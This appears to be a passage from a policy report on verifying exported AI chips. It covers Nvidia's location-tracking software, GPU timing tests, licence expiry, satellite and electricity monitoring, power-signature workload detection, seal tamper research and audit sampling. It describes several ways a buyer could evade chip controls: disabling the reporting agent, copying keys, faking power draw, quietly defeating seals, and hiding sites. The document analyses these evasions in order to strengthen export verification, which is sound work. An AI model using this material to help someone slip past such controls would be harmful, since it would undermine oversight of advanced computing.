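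Nvidia introduced the service as optional. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that it was unlikely to work against smuggling because operators could decline it. Nvidia has since made it harder to refuse. In November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which relayed the Bloomberg report, adds that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer.

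The requirement Nvidia announced on 30 November goes further, because it applies to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, less than a quarter of the estimated number smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to companies that refuse, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

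The announcement supports Representative Foster's account that Nvidia privately considered tracking feasible, and it weakens the industry association's claim that tracking might not be feasible. But it shows only that location reporting works when the customer cooperates. A customer who wants to deceive Nvidia has several easy ways to do so.

Nvidia's manual page *Usage* explains how an operator can stop the agent with one command. Another command deletes the agent's credentials, after which it sends nothing until someone enrols it again. The operator also enters the label that assigns each server to a site. Nvidia can digitally sign an inventory report, but the signature proves only that Nvidia issued it. If the operator entered the wrong site, the signed report could repeat the error.

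It is also unclear how much of the data the GPU itself signs. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese article that credits The Register, describes a factory-installed certificate that signs everything, including power use, temperature and network delay. Nvidia's own description mentions only signed measurements of the GPU's state. This difference has limited importance, because if software on the buyer's server measures the delay before it is signed, the signature would protect whatever number the software supplied, true or false. The exporter avoids this problem if its own landmark does the timing.

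Bloomberg recently found Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the servers to an unnamed customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. If the Malaysian customer had enrolled the servers in the tool before they were moved, their reports would have stopped or their reply times would have jumped. If it had never enrolled them, they would have sent no reports and the tool would have shown no change. An exporter therefore needs a register of every chip it sells, with a date by which each must first report. IAPS also recommends a central register.

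### Timing tests that need a real GPU

A cheap computer with a copied key can sign a random number, but it can't compute as fast as an AI chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) studied tests that use this difference, mainly to see whether an outsider could tell how busy a GPU is when the buyer may have altered both the GPU and the server. A remote computer sends the GPU a new puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should come later.

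| Test | What the GPU must do | What a late answer may show |
|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Try inputs until one gives a result below a target | Other work is using the parallel circuits |
| Sequential puzzle | Carry out a long chain of steps, each needing the last result | Something interrupted the calculation |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large matrices made from a random seed | The circuits used for AI are busy or absent |
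| Memory test | Process a large block of data held in the GPU's own memory | The data was somewhere else |

How long the hash search takes depends on luck. If one input in a billion works, the GPU needs a billion attempts on average, but any one search may take a small fraction of that or several times as many. The typical deviation is about as large as the average itself, so the tester has to average many rounds. Averaging 100 rounds reduces the typical error to about 10%. Matrix multiplication takes a much more predictable amount of time and resembles real AI work more closely. Monfared and colleagues cite analyses finding that more than 90% of the arithmetic in large language models involves matrix multiplication.

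A buyer might try to pass by pausing a forbidden job whenever a puzzle arrived. The memory test makes this harder, because the job's data would still fill the GPU's memory. An H100 reads its own memory at about 3,350 gigabytes a second, but its link to the rest of the server carries only about 64 gigabytes a second. Processing 60 gigabytes would therefore take about 18 milliseconds if the data were in the GPU's memory and nearly a second if it had to cross the link. That difference is easy to detect even over the internet. But the test would also push an honest customer's data out of memory, so an exporter could not run it often.

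Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as rough indicators of use and do not claim they would withstand every attack. They found that timing and memory delays could reveal meaningful patterns of use, and they acknowledge that some puzzles consume a lot of power.

Combined with a location check, such puzzles would make copied keys less useful. The computer in Johor would need a GPU of similar power, or it would have to forward the puzzle to Shanghai, which would add a delay. The exporter would have to test many chips at once, because a single GPU in Johor could answer for 1,000 chips tested one after another. Answering for all 1,000 at once would take about 1,000 GPUs, and a buyer who had that many at the declared site would have much less reason to move the originals.

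A fingerprint could go further and identify the individual chip. Manufacturing leaves small differences between chips of the same design. These differences give a PUF its key, and they can also affect a chip's speed and power use. An exporter could record each chip's pattern before shipment and compare it with later measurements. Copying the key would not copy the pattern, but an attacker who had studied the chip might write software to imitate it. The pattern would also have to stay recognisable as the chip heated up and aged. Even rare chance matches would matter in a large fleet. If one in every 10,000 pairs of chips matched by chance, each chip in a fleet of 100,000 would match about ten others.

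### Why reports stop

A facility has gone dark when the exporter loses the reports or access that showed where its chips were and how the buyer used them. Most missing reports will have ordinary causes. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes describe a bug in which a frozen driver stopped the agent from sending data. In another, a single GPU that the software couldn't see stopped the agent from sending the first report for any GPU in that server. Nvidia also warns that a firewall may block the simple messages customers use to test the connection.

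| What falls silent | Innocent causes | Hostile causes |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | Hardware fault, frozen driver, replacement | Theft, or laboratory work on its key |
| One server or rack | Failed update, expired credentials, repairs | Resale, or unreported work on disconnected machines |
| One site | Cut cable, power failure, firewall change, bankruptcy | Moving the chips, or hiding a forbidden training run |
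| Many sites at once | Fault in the exporter's servers, bad software release, broken undersea cable | A government order to stop reporting |

Software errors can also hide a problem or suggest one that doesn't exist. An early version of Fleet Intelligence continued to show some GPUs as running after serious errors, and a later one gave duplicate serial numbers for Nvidia's GB200, which an investigator could have mistaken for signs of copying. The agent also sends a regular "up" signal, and the operator's screen shows when Nvidia last received one. It comes from a program on the buyer's server, so it proves that the program is running but not that the GPU is there. The exporter should count a chip as present only if it has received a recent reply signed with the chip's own key.

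If the alarm in a secure enclosure erased the signing key, as it could in a design like flexHEG, each valid report would show that the alarm had not gone off, as well as that the chip was in contact. If the reports stopped, the alarm would be one more possible cause, and the exporter could not tell from a distance whether an attack had set it off or it was a false alarm.

#### One missing chip and one missing site

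Suppose an exporter expects a daily report from each of 100,000 chips, and each has a 0.1% chance of missing it for innocent reasons. On a normal day:

100,000 × 0.001 = 100 chips are silent

If the failures are independent, the total will usually be between 80 and 120. The exporter can learn almost nothing from one missing chip, and investigating every one would mean about 36,500 cases a year.

The same total is much more informative if the missing chips are at the same site. If the 100,000 chips are spread evenly over 100 sites, each site should have about one silent chip a day. The chance that ten or more of a site's 1,000 chips would fall silent independently on the same day is about one in nine million, and the chance that all 1,000 would is 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰. If a whole site falls silent, a single cause must therefore have affected all its chips, but that cause could be a cut cable.

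The length of a silence helps to distinguish an innocent outage from a deliberate disconnection. Suppose that 100 sites each lose their connection innocently once a year, and that ten of these outages last more than a day and one lasts more than a week. Suppose also that one operator a year deliberately disconnects a site and leaves it disconnected. The chance that a silence is deliberate is then 1 in 101 when it begins, 1 in 11 after a day and 1 in 2 after a week. These rates are invented, but they show how quickly the odds can change.

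| Time since the site's last report | Innocent sites still silent, per year | Deliberate cases | Chance that the silence is deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few minutes | 100 | 1 | 1 in 101 |
| One day | 10 | 1 | 1 in 11 |
| One week | 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 |

An exporter could therefore begin with an automatic message, phone the operator within hours and prepare an inspection after a day. It should also check whether the site's power or internet supplier has reported a fault, because an operator could time a disconnection to match a real outage.

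A buyer could instead steal chips slowly and report them as ordinary failures. If 5% of chips need physical repair each year and each repair takes a week, about 96 of the 100,000 will be out of service at any time, which accounts for nearly all the chips expected to be silent. About 5,000 chips would fail this way each year, and that total would often vary by 70 in either direction by chance. A buyer who stole 100 chips over the year and reported them broken would probably escape notice. To prevent this, the exporter could require the buyer to return each failed chip before getting a replacement.

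### What a slow response costs

An alarm doesn't stop the chips. Suppose a site with 10,000 chips goes dark and the exporter takes 14 days to get an explanation, arrange access and intervene. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed for a common number format, the buyer gets:

10,000 chips × 14 days × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations

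Each day of delay adds 3.5 × 10²³ operations, so an exporter that responded in four days instead of 14 would deny the buyer about 70% of the operations it would otherwise get. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take these chips about 290 days, so the exporter could stop it by acting within weeks. The buyer could finish a smaller run, such as adapting an existing model for a military purpose, before the exporter responded.

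The 14-day figure also depends on somebody being able to make the buyer stop. Nvidia said in 2025 that its GPUs have no feature that lets it or anyone else disable them remotely. If a buyer refuses entry and its government supports it, the exporter can withhold new chips, repairs and software, but the chips already there can keep working for years.

### Licences that expire without reports

A licence that expires reverses this arrangement if the exporter renews it only when the reports arrive. If the reports stop, the chip stops working when its last licence runs out. This needs licence circuits or firmware that the buyer can't bypass.

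The exporter has to choose how long each licence lasts. The next table uses the same invented outage rates as before and assumes that chips renew so often that their licences always have almost the full term left.

| Length of licence | Most work 10,000 chips can do after going dark | Innocent sites stopped per year, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²³ operations | 10 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations | 1 |
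| 14 days | 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations | Fewer than 1 |

A 14-day licence allows as much work as a 14-day response to an alarm, but it limits the total even if the exporter never gets into the site. One-day licences would reduce the work by more than 90% but stop ten innocent sites a year. If each stoppage lasted two days and an idle chip loses about $20 in value a day, ten sites of 1,000 chips would lose about $400,000. That is very little for a fleet worth $3 billion, but it doesn't account for the operators' customers, who might include hospitals or banks and might not accept a supplier that a cut cable could shut down.

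A seven-day licence looks like a reasonable compromise on these figures. The exporter could also slow a silent chip before stopping it. IAPS mentions slowing the connections between chips until the owner explains the silence. This would hamper a large training run, which needs chips to exchange data quickly, but each chip could still serve ordinary users.

Expiry also deals with chips that never enrol. A smuggler could sell chips to someone who never connects them to Nvidia's service. An alarm system would register them only as missing, but under a licence scheme they would not work at all. The exporter also would not have to act at once when chips were not reporting for a harmless reason, as the H200s held up in Hong Kong would have been, because a chip in a warehouse isn't using its licence.

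The main objection to expiring licences is that they let the exporter shut down a foreign data centre by not renewing them. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that checking a chip's location adds no real opening for attackers, whereas the ability to disable chips remotely does. Whoever holds that ability might misuse it, and an outsider might gain access to it. Buyers would probably accept reports more readily than licences, and Nvidia has offered only reports.

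Licence checks and regular reports also fail in different ways. A buyer who defeats the licence check can stop reporting and keep using the chips, but the exporter will notice the missing reports. If the buyer instead uses copied keys to keep sending false reports, the exporter won't be alerted and may keep issuing licences. An exporter that used both measures would still need a way to check sites without relying on the chips.

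## Watching a facility from outside and inspecting it

Even a buyer who disconnects a chip or copies its key can't easily hide the electricity a large site uses, the heat it gives off or the building itself. An exporter can observe some of this by satellite and some through the power company, but it has to send people to inspect the rest.

### What satellite images show

The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images to find and measure data centres for a public database. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and calculate how much heat they could remove. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the result is an estimate of how much power the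 computers draw. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the estimated cooling capacity, based on seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, was 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit.

Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI calculates that 80% of the time, its estimate of the computers' power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site that uses 10 MW, about enough for 10,000 H100s, the estimate would usually fall between 7 and 14 MW. That is too imprecise to show whether the buyer has removed 1,000 chips. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

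Analysts can use a site's cooling equipment to estimate how much power the site could draw, but they need other evidence to tell whether it is running. Moving fan blades leave coloured streaks in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats such streaks on the cooling fans, along with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings were operating.

Infrared images show heat directly. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu released an infrared image of an American cryptocurrency-mining data centre in which cooling systems and substations stood out. The site uses 700 MW, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, so the image is little guide to how a 10 MW site would look. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that a working data centre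 may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips run and need cooling constantly. A series of images might therefore show that a site had shut down. None of these works gives an error rate for that judgement.

Satellites also can't show what a site computes. Scher and Thiergart doubt that images can even distinguish AI data centres from others, and Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a site. If a site stops reporting and goes cold, it has probably lost power or its chips are gone. If it stays warm, someone is probably still using it, but it could have stopped reporting because of a cut cable or a forbidden training run.

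### Grid connections and electricity records

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, about as much as an average American home. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with supporting analysis, points out that public satellite images already show the transmission lines of plants that need about as much power as a large AI data center. A site's grid connection limits how much power it can draw from the grid, though the site may also have its own gas turbines.

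Electricity records are more useful because they show actual use over time. Suppose a buyer reports that half of its 10,000 chips have broken, but the site continues to draw 10 MW. The exporter would have good reason to ask what was using the power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) describes collecting such data through measuring devices on the grid or through espionage. The draft treaty's analysis argues that states would share electricity data more readily than other intelligence. An exporter would still depend on a power company that may answer to the buyer's government.

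A buyer could also fake normal use by secretly moving all 10,000 chips elsewhere and running 10 MW of electric heaters in their place. At an assumed eight cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $7 million a year, compared with $300 million for the chips at $30,000 each. Heat and electricity use therefore show that something is running, but only an inspection or a reliable reply from the chips can show what it is.

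| Evidence | Is the site running? | How much? | What does it compute? | Error rate in these works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary satellite image | Sometimes, from moving fans and parked cars | Cooling capacity only | No | Within a factor of 1.4 for 80% of power estimates |
| Infrared image | Probably, for a large site | Very roughly | No | None given |
| Grid connection | No | Upper limit on grid power | No | None given |
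| Electricity records | Yes | Yes, apart from power generated on site | No | None given |

### Checking declared work by its electric current

Measuring a single chip's current many times a second can help show whether it is training a model or answering users' questions, because the two tasks load the chip differently and produce different patterns of current. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a preprint dated 24 November, Kimpson (2026) tested whether an outside observer could use these patterns to check a buyer's account of its work.

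Kimpson clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current without touching the wire inside, around a supply cable of one Nvidia H200. Kimpson sampled the coil's signal about 200,000 times a second for a total of 23.4 hours, then divided the recordings into five-second windows and reduced each to 25 numbers describing its pattern. A statistical model trained only on permitted work (idling, reading users' prompts and generating answers) scored each new window by how much it differed from that work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of a separate set of recordings of permitted work exceeded.

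The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways, for example by mixing it with permitted work. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of the windows in which the chip was generating answers and 0.1% of those in which it was idle. Kimpson also ran the model as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when it flagged three of five successive windows. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

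Earlier studies built their models from examples of forbidden work. Kimpson reports that two of these studies identified AI training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but that detection fell as low as 43% against a disguise the model had not learned. A model of permitted work doesn't need examples of each disguise, but its alarms are less specific, because an undeclared weather simulation would trigger them just as AI training would.

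One false alarm in 8.8 hours is also too many for a large site. At that rate, 10,000 chips with one monitor each would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The true rate could be much higher, because the chip was idle for nearly all of those 8.8 hours. It spent only 28 minutes generating answers, and having no false alarms in that time is statistically compatible with a rate of about six an hour. An exporter could ignore alarms unless hundreds of chips raised them together, since a large training run uses many chips at once, but it would then miss small jobs.

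#### When the reference recordings are wrong

The method depends on the recordings of permitted work, which Kimpson calls the reference. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference entirely, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so an exporter would notice that mistake at once.

Other mistakes gave no warning. When the model had not learned idling but the recordings used to set the threshold included it, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. Similarly, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of threshold recordings completely hid one kind of disguised training. If a monitor raises no alarms, then, the buyer may be complying or the monitor may not be working.

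The exporter would have to supervise the recordings. It would also have to spread them over several days, because a model made from one short session wrongly flagged 29% of answer-generating windows on other days. From time to time, it would have to run known training on the chip to confirm that the alarm still works. This test has to include training that closely resembles permitted work, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training after the 90-second addition, so a test with only undisguised training would have missed the addition's effect.

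#### From one chip to a facility

Kimpson tested one chip running a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than leading models. The experiment did not use one coil to monitor several chips or examine training spread across many servers. All the permitted work came from a single model, whereas a cloud company runs many customers' programs and would need recordings of each kind of program. Kimpson also did not test a buyer who adjusts the disguise in response to the monitor. The closest result at facility scale comes from another 2026 study by Kimpson and colleagues, which detected hidden training in simulated data on a data centre's power use.

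The experiment also assumed that the buyer could not touch the coil. In a real data centre, the exporter or an auditor would have to install sensors on thousands of cables and make sure nobody moved one to a different cable or fed it a false signal. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say engineers still have to develop or identify suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures. They expect the analysis to need separate computers that both sides trust.

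The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a power meter that could detect tampering and attest to its own readings. Such a meter should be easier to protect than an AI chip because it gives off little heat and handles little data. An exporter could also add meters to chips it has already sold, though the buyer would have to let the installers in. These chips include H200s, which can't perform Fleet Intelligence's signed daily check.

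### Seals and cameras in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long inspected sites that belong to the party under suspicion. Wasil and colleagues note that it routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what states tell it and to plan inspections. Inspectors count nuclear material and seal its containers, and cameras record the area between visits. A common IAEA seal, according to Nuclear Engineering International, is a coin-sized copper and brass cap that snaps shut over a loop of wire and can be used only once. A broken seal means someone may have opened the container, and camera footage can help explain why.

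An auditor could seal server lids or rack doors in the same way, but technicians open servers far more often than anyone opens a container in long-term storage. At the 5% annual repair rate assumed earlier, a site with 10,000 chips would have about ten repairs a week, each breaking a seal for a legitimate reason. The exporter would need a resident inspector, or footage clear enough to show what the technician did.

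#### How seals perform under attack

Roger Johnston's team, first at Los Alamos and later at Argonne National Laboratory, spent years trying to defeat seals, that is, to open and reseal them without detection. *Nuclear safeguards and security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) reported that the hundreds of seals the team had studied included at least 20 in nuclear use, and that the team could defeat all of these quickly with simple tools. *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010) gave results for 244 seal designs, 19% of which had a role in nuclear safeguards.

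| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to devise a successful attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of each further attack | 62 cents | 9 cents |

In the break-even inequality, both the development cost, F, and the cost per device, m, were close to zero. Paying more for a seal barely helped, since each extra dollar added only about a quarter of a second to the attack time.

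Inspectors did not make up for the weakness of the seals. At a 2006 symposium, 71 tamper-detection specialists examined packaging that a college student had tampered with by simple methods, and they did no better than chance.

These results are old and come from one team, which was also promoting its own designs, so current seals may be better. Johnston and Warner also say that most of the attacks have simple, cheap countermeasures if inspectors know the likely attacks and have practised spotting them. An exporter would therefore gain little from buying good seals without training its auditors.

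Johnston and colleagues argue that ordinary seals have a basic flaw because they must preserve the evidence of an opening until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to repair the damage or fit a counterfeit. They propose storing a secret in the seal at installation and erasing it when someone opens the container. A counterfeit would fail because the attacker doesn't know the secret. One prototype used less than $8 of parts. Tamper-responsive chips that erase their keys work on the same principle, and these seals share some of their problems, including battery life and false alarms. *Color-changing materials could safeguard nuclear material, other valuable substances* (Rappe, 2024) describes another approach, a Sandia National Laboratories prototype containing beads that turn brown when someone tampers with it.

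Who attaches the seal also matters. Under a treaty, inspectors may only be allowed to watch while the facility's own staff attach it. Johnston and colleagues warn that an employee could leave a seal partly open or secretly swap it for another. An exporter could require, as a condition of sale, that its own auditor attach and remove the seals.

### How many chips to check

An auditor can't examine every chip at a large site but can choose some at random. Let f be the share of chips that the buyer has altered and q the chance that a check on an altered chip detects the alteration. One check then finds an altered chip with probability qf and finds nothing with probability 1 − qf. The chance that n checks find at least one is:

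1 − (1 − qf)ⁿ

If the buyer has altered 1% of the chips and every check is perfect, the chance of finding at least one altered chip in 300 checks is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If a check detects an altered chip only half the time, the auditor needs about 600 checks for the same chance. The table shows approximately how many checks the auditor needs for a 95% chance.

| Share of chips altered | Every alteration detected | Half detected | One in ten detected |
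|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 60 | 300 |
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |

The size of the site hardly affects these numbers unless the auditor checks a large part of it, so a sample of 300 works about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. If each check takes half an hour, four people could do 300 in about a week. But if only ten chips among 10,000 have been altered, the auditor would have to check a quarter to a third of the site to be likely to find at least one, even with perfect checks. Random checks are therefore a poor defence when a few altered devices can remove a limit on many others, as devices that bridge separate clusters can.

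Examining more chips doesn't help if the check can't detect the method of attack, because q is then zero. A visual inspection might find a wire soldered to a board, but it would miss an ion-beam edit inside the silicon. The exporter can estimate q by altering some chips, mixing them with untouched ones and seeing how many of the altered chips the auditors find.

Fewer checks may be enough to deter a buyer with much to lose. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of discovery added $100 million to the expected cost of an attack. If the buyer had altered 1% of its chips, 11 perfect checks would be enough for a 10% chance of discovery.

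### Advance notice and refused access

Random selection doesn't help if the buyer can prepare the site beforehand. One hundred altered chips would fit in 13 eight-chip servers, which a few technicians could probably replace within a day. Rehman objects to the Chip Security Act for this reason. Its March text accepts "periodic" on-site audits, which don't have to be random or at short notice, so a buyer could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors make surprise visits as well as scheduled ones. The quoted clause wouldn't stop the Commerce Department from insisting on surprise visits, though.

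Inspectors may have to give some notice, because foreign inspectors may need visas and a cloud company has to protect its customers' data. The exporter could require the buyer to move nothing between the notice and the visit. Electricity records would be a weak check on this, because removing 100 of 10,000 chips reduces power use by only about 1%. A camera at the loading bay would be better if the buyer could not tamper with it.

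Visits are expensive, so exporters need to choose them carefully. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommends on-site inspections mainly for high-risk exports. Video tours cost less, but a buyer can stage them or fake the footage with AI. Like Feldgoise, Avellar suggests sending inspectors when a timed location check looks wrong. Independent auditors could do much of the inspection work, but the US government has no system for accrediting them.

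A buyer may refuse to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation practice, a refusal can be presumed to indicate a violation, and that an agreement can make refusal itself a breach. An export licence could do the same, which would let the exporter stop deliveries and support without first proving what had happened inside the facility.

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often honest operators refuse. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operator of a silent site is cheating, as there was after a week in the earlier example, and that 80% of cheating operators refuse entry but only 5% of honest ones do. A refusal then raises the chance of cheating to about 94%. But if the buyer's government forbids all such inspections, every operator refuses, and the chance stays at 50%. The exporter would then have to decide whether to sell chips to a country where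 it can't inspect them.

### Chips at undeclared sites

An inspection can show that chips are missing, but finding them is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre has to be for outside observers to probably miss it. The paper relies heavily on one small test of a program that searches satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample, or about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four below that size.

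Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A 10 MW site usually needs large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

The test's detection rate also doesn't measure how many ordinary buildings such a search would flag. If the search wrongly flagged one building in 1,000, checking a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads. Electricity records could eliminate some of them, but factories and cryptocurrency mines also use large, steady amounts of power.

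Even a large site can go unnoticed if its owner hides it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to a company. They think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave around a million unaccounted for. They conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Epoch AI's database of sites covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026 (plausible range 30% to 79%).

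The estimated 450,000 smuggled chips could be hidden without a secret bunker. They could be spread over 450 sites of about 1 MW each, or installed in large, well-known data centres, where a few more racks would change nothing visible from outside.

Someone willing to build a special site could put it underground or in the sea. Scher and Thiergart note that governments already have methods for detecting underground construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) cites a study that used satellites to track warm water from a 5,900 MW Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km. But that plant discharged its water at one point on the surface, and computers spread through deep water would warm the surface much less. The ships and equipment needed to install them would be easier to spot than the heat.

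People may be the best source of information about small or well-hidden sites. Bloomberg's journalists, for example, found the Blackwell hardware in Shanghai. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. A site with 1,000 chips needs few staff, so it has few potential informants.

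The exporter may also have no right to enter a site after finding it. A licence can require the buyer to admit inspectors, but it doesn't bind a company that acquired the chips from a smuggler. The exporter would need help from the government where the site is, and that government may want the chips to stay. If inspectors get in, they will need a register of sold chips to trace the original buyer. Rehman notes that the March text of the Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to keep such a register but would not require it to.

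## How a standard could be written and tested

The March text of the Chip Security Act calls for "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted a chip, but the clauses that Rehman quotes don't specify how reliable it must be. Calling for "tamper-proof" chips would not be specific enough either. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the ability and money to defeat it, and tamper-resistant if defeating it is beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers but not all. The same chip could be tamper-proof against a smuggler and only tamper-resistant against a state, so a standard has to name the attacker.

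### How high to set the standard

Ansari would settle for tamper evidence against states, meaning that an attack should leave traces that someone can find later by inspecting chips, cutting one open to study its layers, or comparing chips with a register. Nuclear safeguards are the main precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency can't shut down a country's reactors remotely, which probably makes its inspectors easier for countries to accept. Tamper evidence is also quicker to develop than a self-destruct system. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI data centres would take two to ten person-years.

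But evidence helps only if someone looks for it and can act on it. Ansari concedes that border detectors can pick up radiation from nuclear material, whereas chips emit nothing comparable. Inspectors could cut open only a small sample of chips, because doing so destroys them.

CNAS proposed raising the standard in stages, from firmware licences through tamper evidence to stronger protection. Commerce would base export licences on the destination and the chip's security features. The exporter would get some protection early, and could find mistakes in friendly countries before relying on the hardware in hostile ones. Congress may also proceed in stages. The Chip Security Act would only show where chips are, but Representative Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would make each advanced processor verify a licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en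 privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

The exporter can't recall chips it sold under the earlier stages, so a buyer who received chips with a weak firmware licence in 2027 could still be running them in 2031. The exporter may also run out of time. Ansari expects the most demanding mechanisms to take six to eight years or more to develop and spread. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, by about 2032 the few countries that now make advanced chips will have lost much of their power to insist on such features.

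Petrie and Aarne would base the standard on the exporter's purpose. They consider tamper evidence enough if the exporter only wants to verify what a buyer has done. If it wants a guarantee about what the buyer will do later, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip before an attacker gets past the protection. For example, if a government obeyed a usage limit for three years and then openly abandoned it, the exporter would learn nothing new from a broken seal. Disabling the chip would stop the government from using it.

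That argument is sound, but it assumes protection that may not exist, since Petrie and Aarne also think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures. They accept the more modest break-even rule for most actors, and cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an imperfect agreement that still made secret violations harder. The example is not reassuring, because the convention has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining.

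#### Doubts about relying on hardware at all

Lennart Heim, who researches the governance of computing power, has raised objections that apply to all three positions. Ansari cites his warning, made with Anderljung and Belfield, that intrusive controls on computing could infringe civil liberties and that centralised control could entrench inequalities of power. A stronger tamper response would make these problems worse, because it would be harder for the buyer to escape a control that someone was abusing.

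Heim has also questioned selling the chips at all. In *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, a CNAS commentary, he and Janet Egan argued that outright sales reduce America's lead in AI for little benefit. Customers who rent computing power never hold the hardware, so they can't attach a probe or open an enclosure. This is a strong argument against selling to a buyer who would attack the chips. But renting requires the operator to know who its customers are and what they are doing, and it doesn't address chips already sold or smuggled.

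Other critics doubt that limits on computing will keep working, even if nobody tampers with the chips. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, and that better algorithms keep reducing the computing a given capability needs. These trends weaken limits on the size of a cluster or a training run. They weaken location checks less, because a chip in Shanghai is in the wrong place however its owner organises the training.

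Much of the disagreement about the standard is over what the exporter can do after discovering an attack. If it can cut off a customer who needs further deliveries, tamper evidence may be enough. Otherwise, it needs hardware that prevents the attack, or it should rent out computing power or refuse the sale.

### Requirements that a test can check

A standard should specify measurable quantities, because words such as "reliable" and "costly" leave room for dispute. One such quantity is the cost of altering each additional chip once the attack works, including the cost of any chips the attacker ruins.

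The standard should also limit how much breaking one chip helps an attacker break others. Testers could give an attack team all the secrets from one chip and measure how much less work the next chip takes. The team will save some time because it has learned the layout, but the secrets should not help.

A detection requirement needs a scale and a period, such as a 95% chance of noticing within a week that the buyer has altered 1% of its chips. It also needs a maximum delay before the alarm, because the buyer can use the chips in the meantime. Finally, it needs a limit on false alarms, or a designer could pass by making the sensors so sensitive that they react to an ordinary fan.

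#### Three kinds of buyer

The figures in this table are illustrative. They assume that each buyer has 10,000 chips, which cost $30,000 each.

| Requirement | Allied cloud firm | Buyer in a country with high diversion risk | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of altering each further chip | $2,000 | Over $30,000 | Over $100,000 |
| Spread of one break | Maker can repair it within a month | One chip's secrets don't help with the next | The same, even if the attacker has the design documents |
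| Chance of detection if 1% of chips are altered or moved | 3% a year | 95% within a week | Of little use without prevention |
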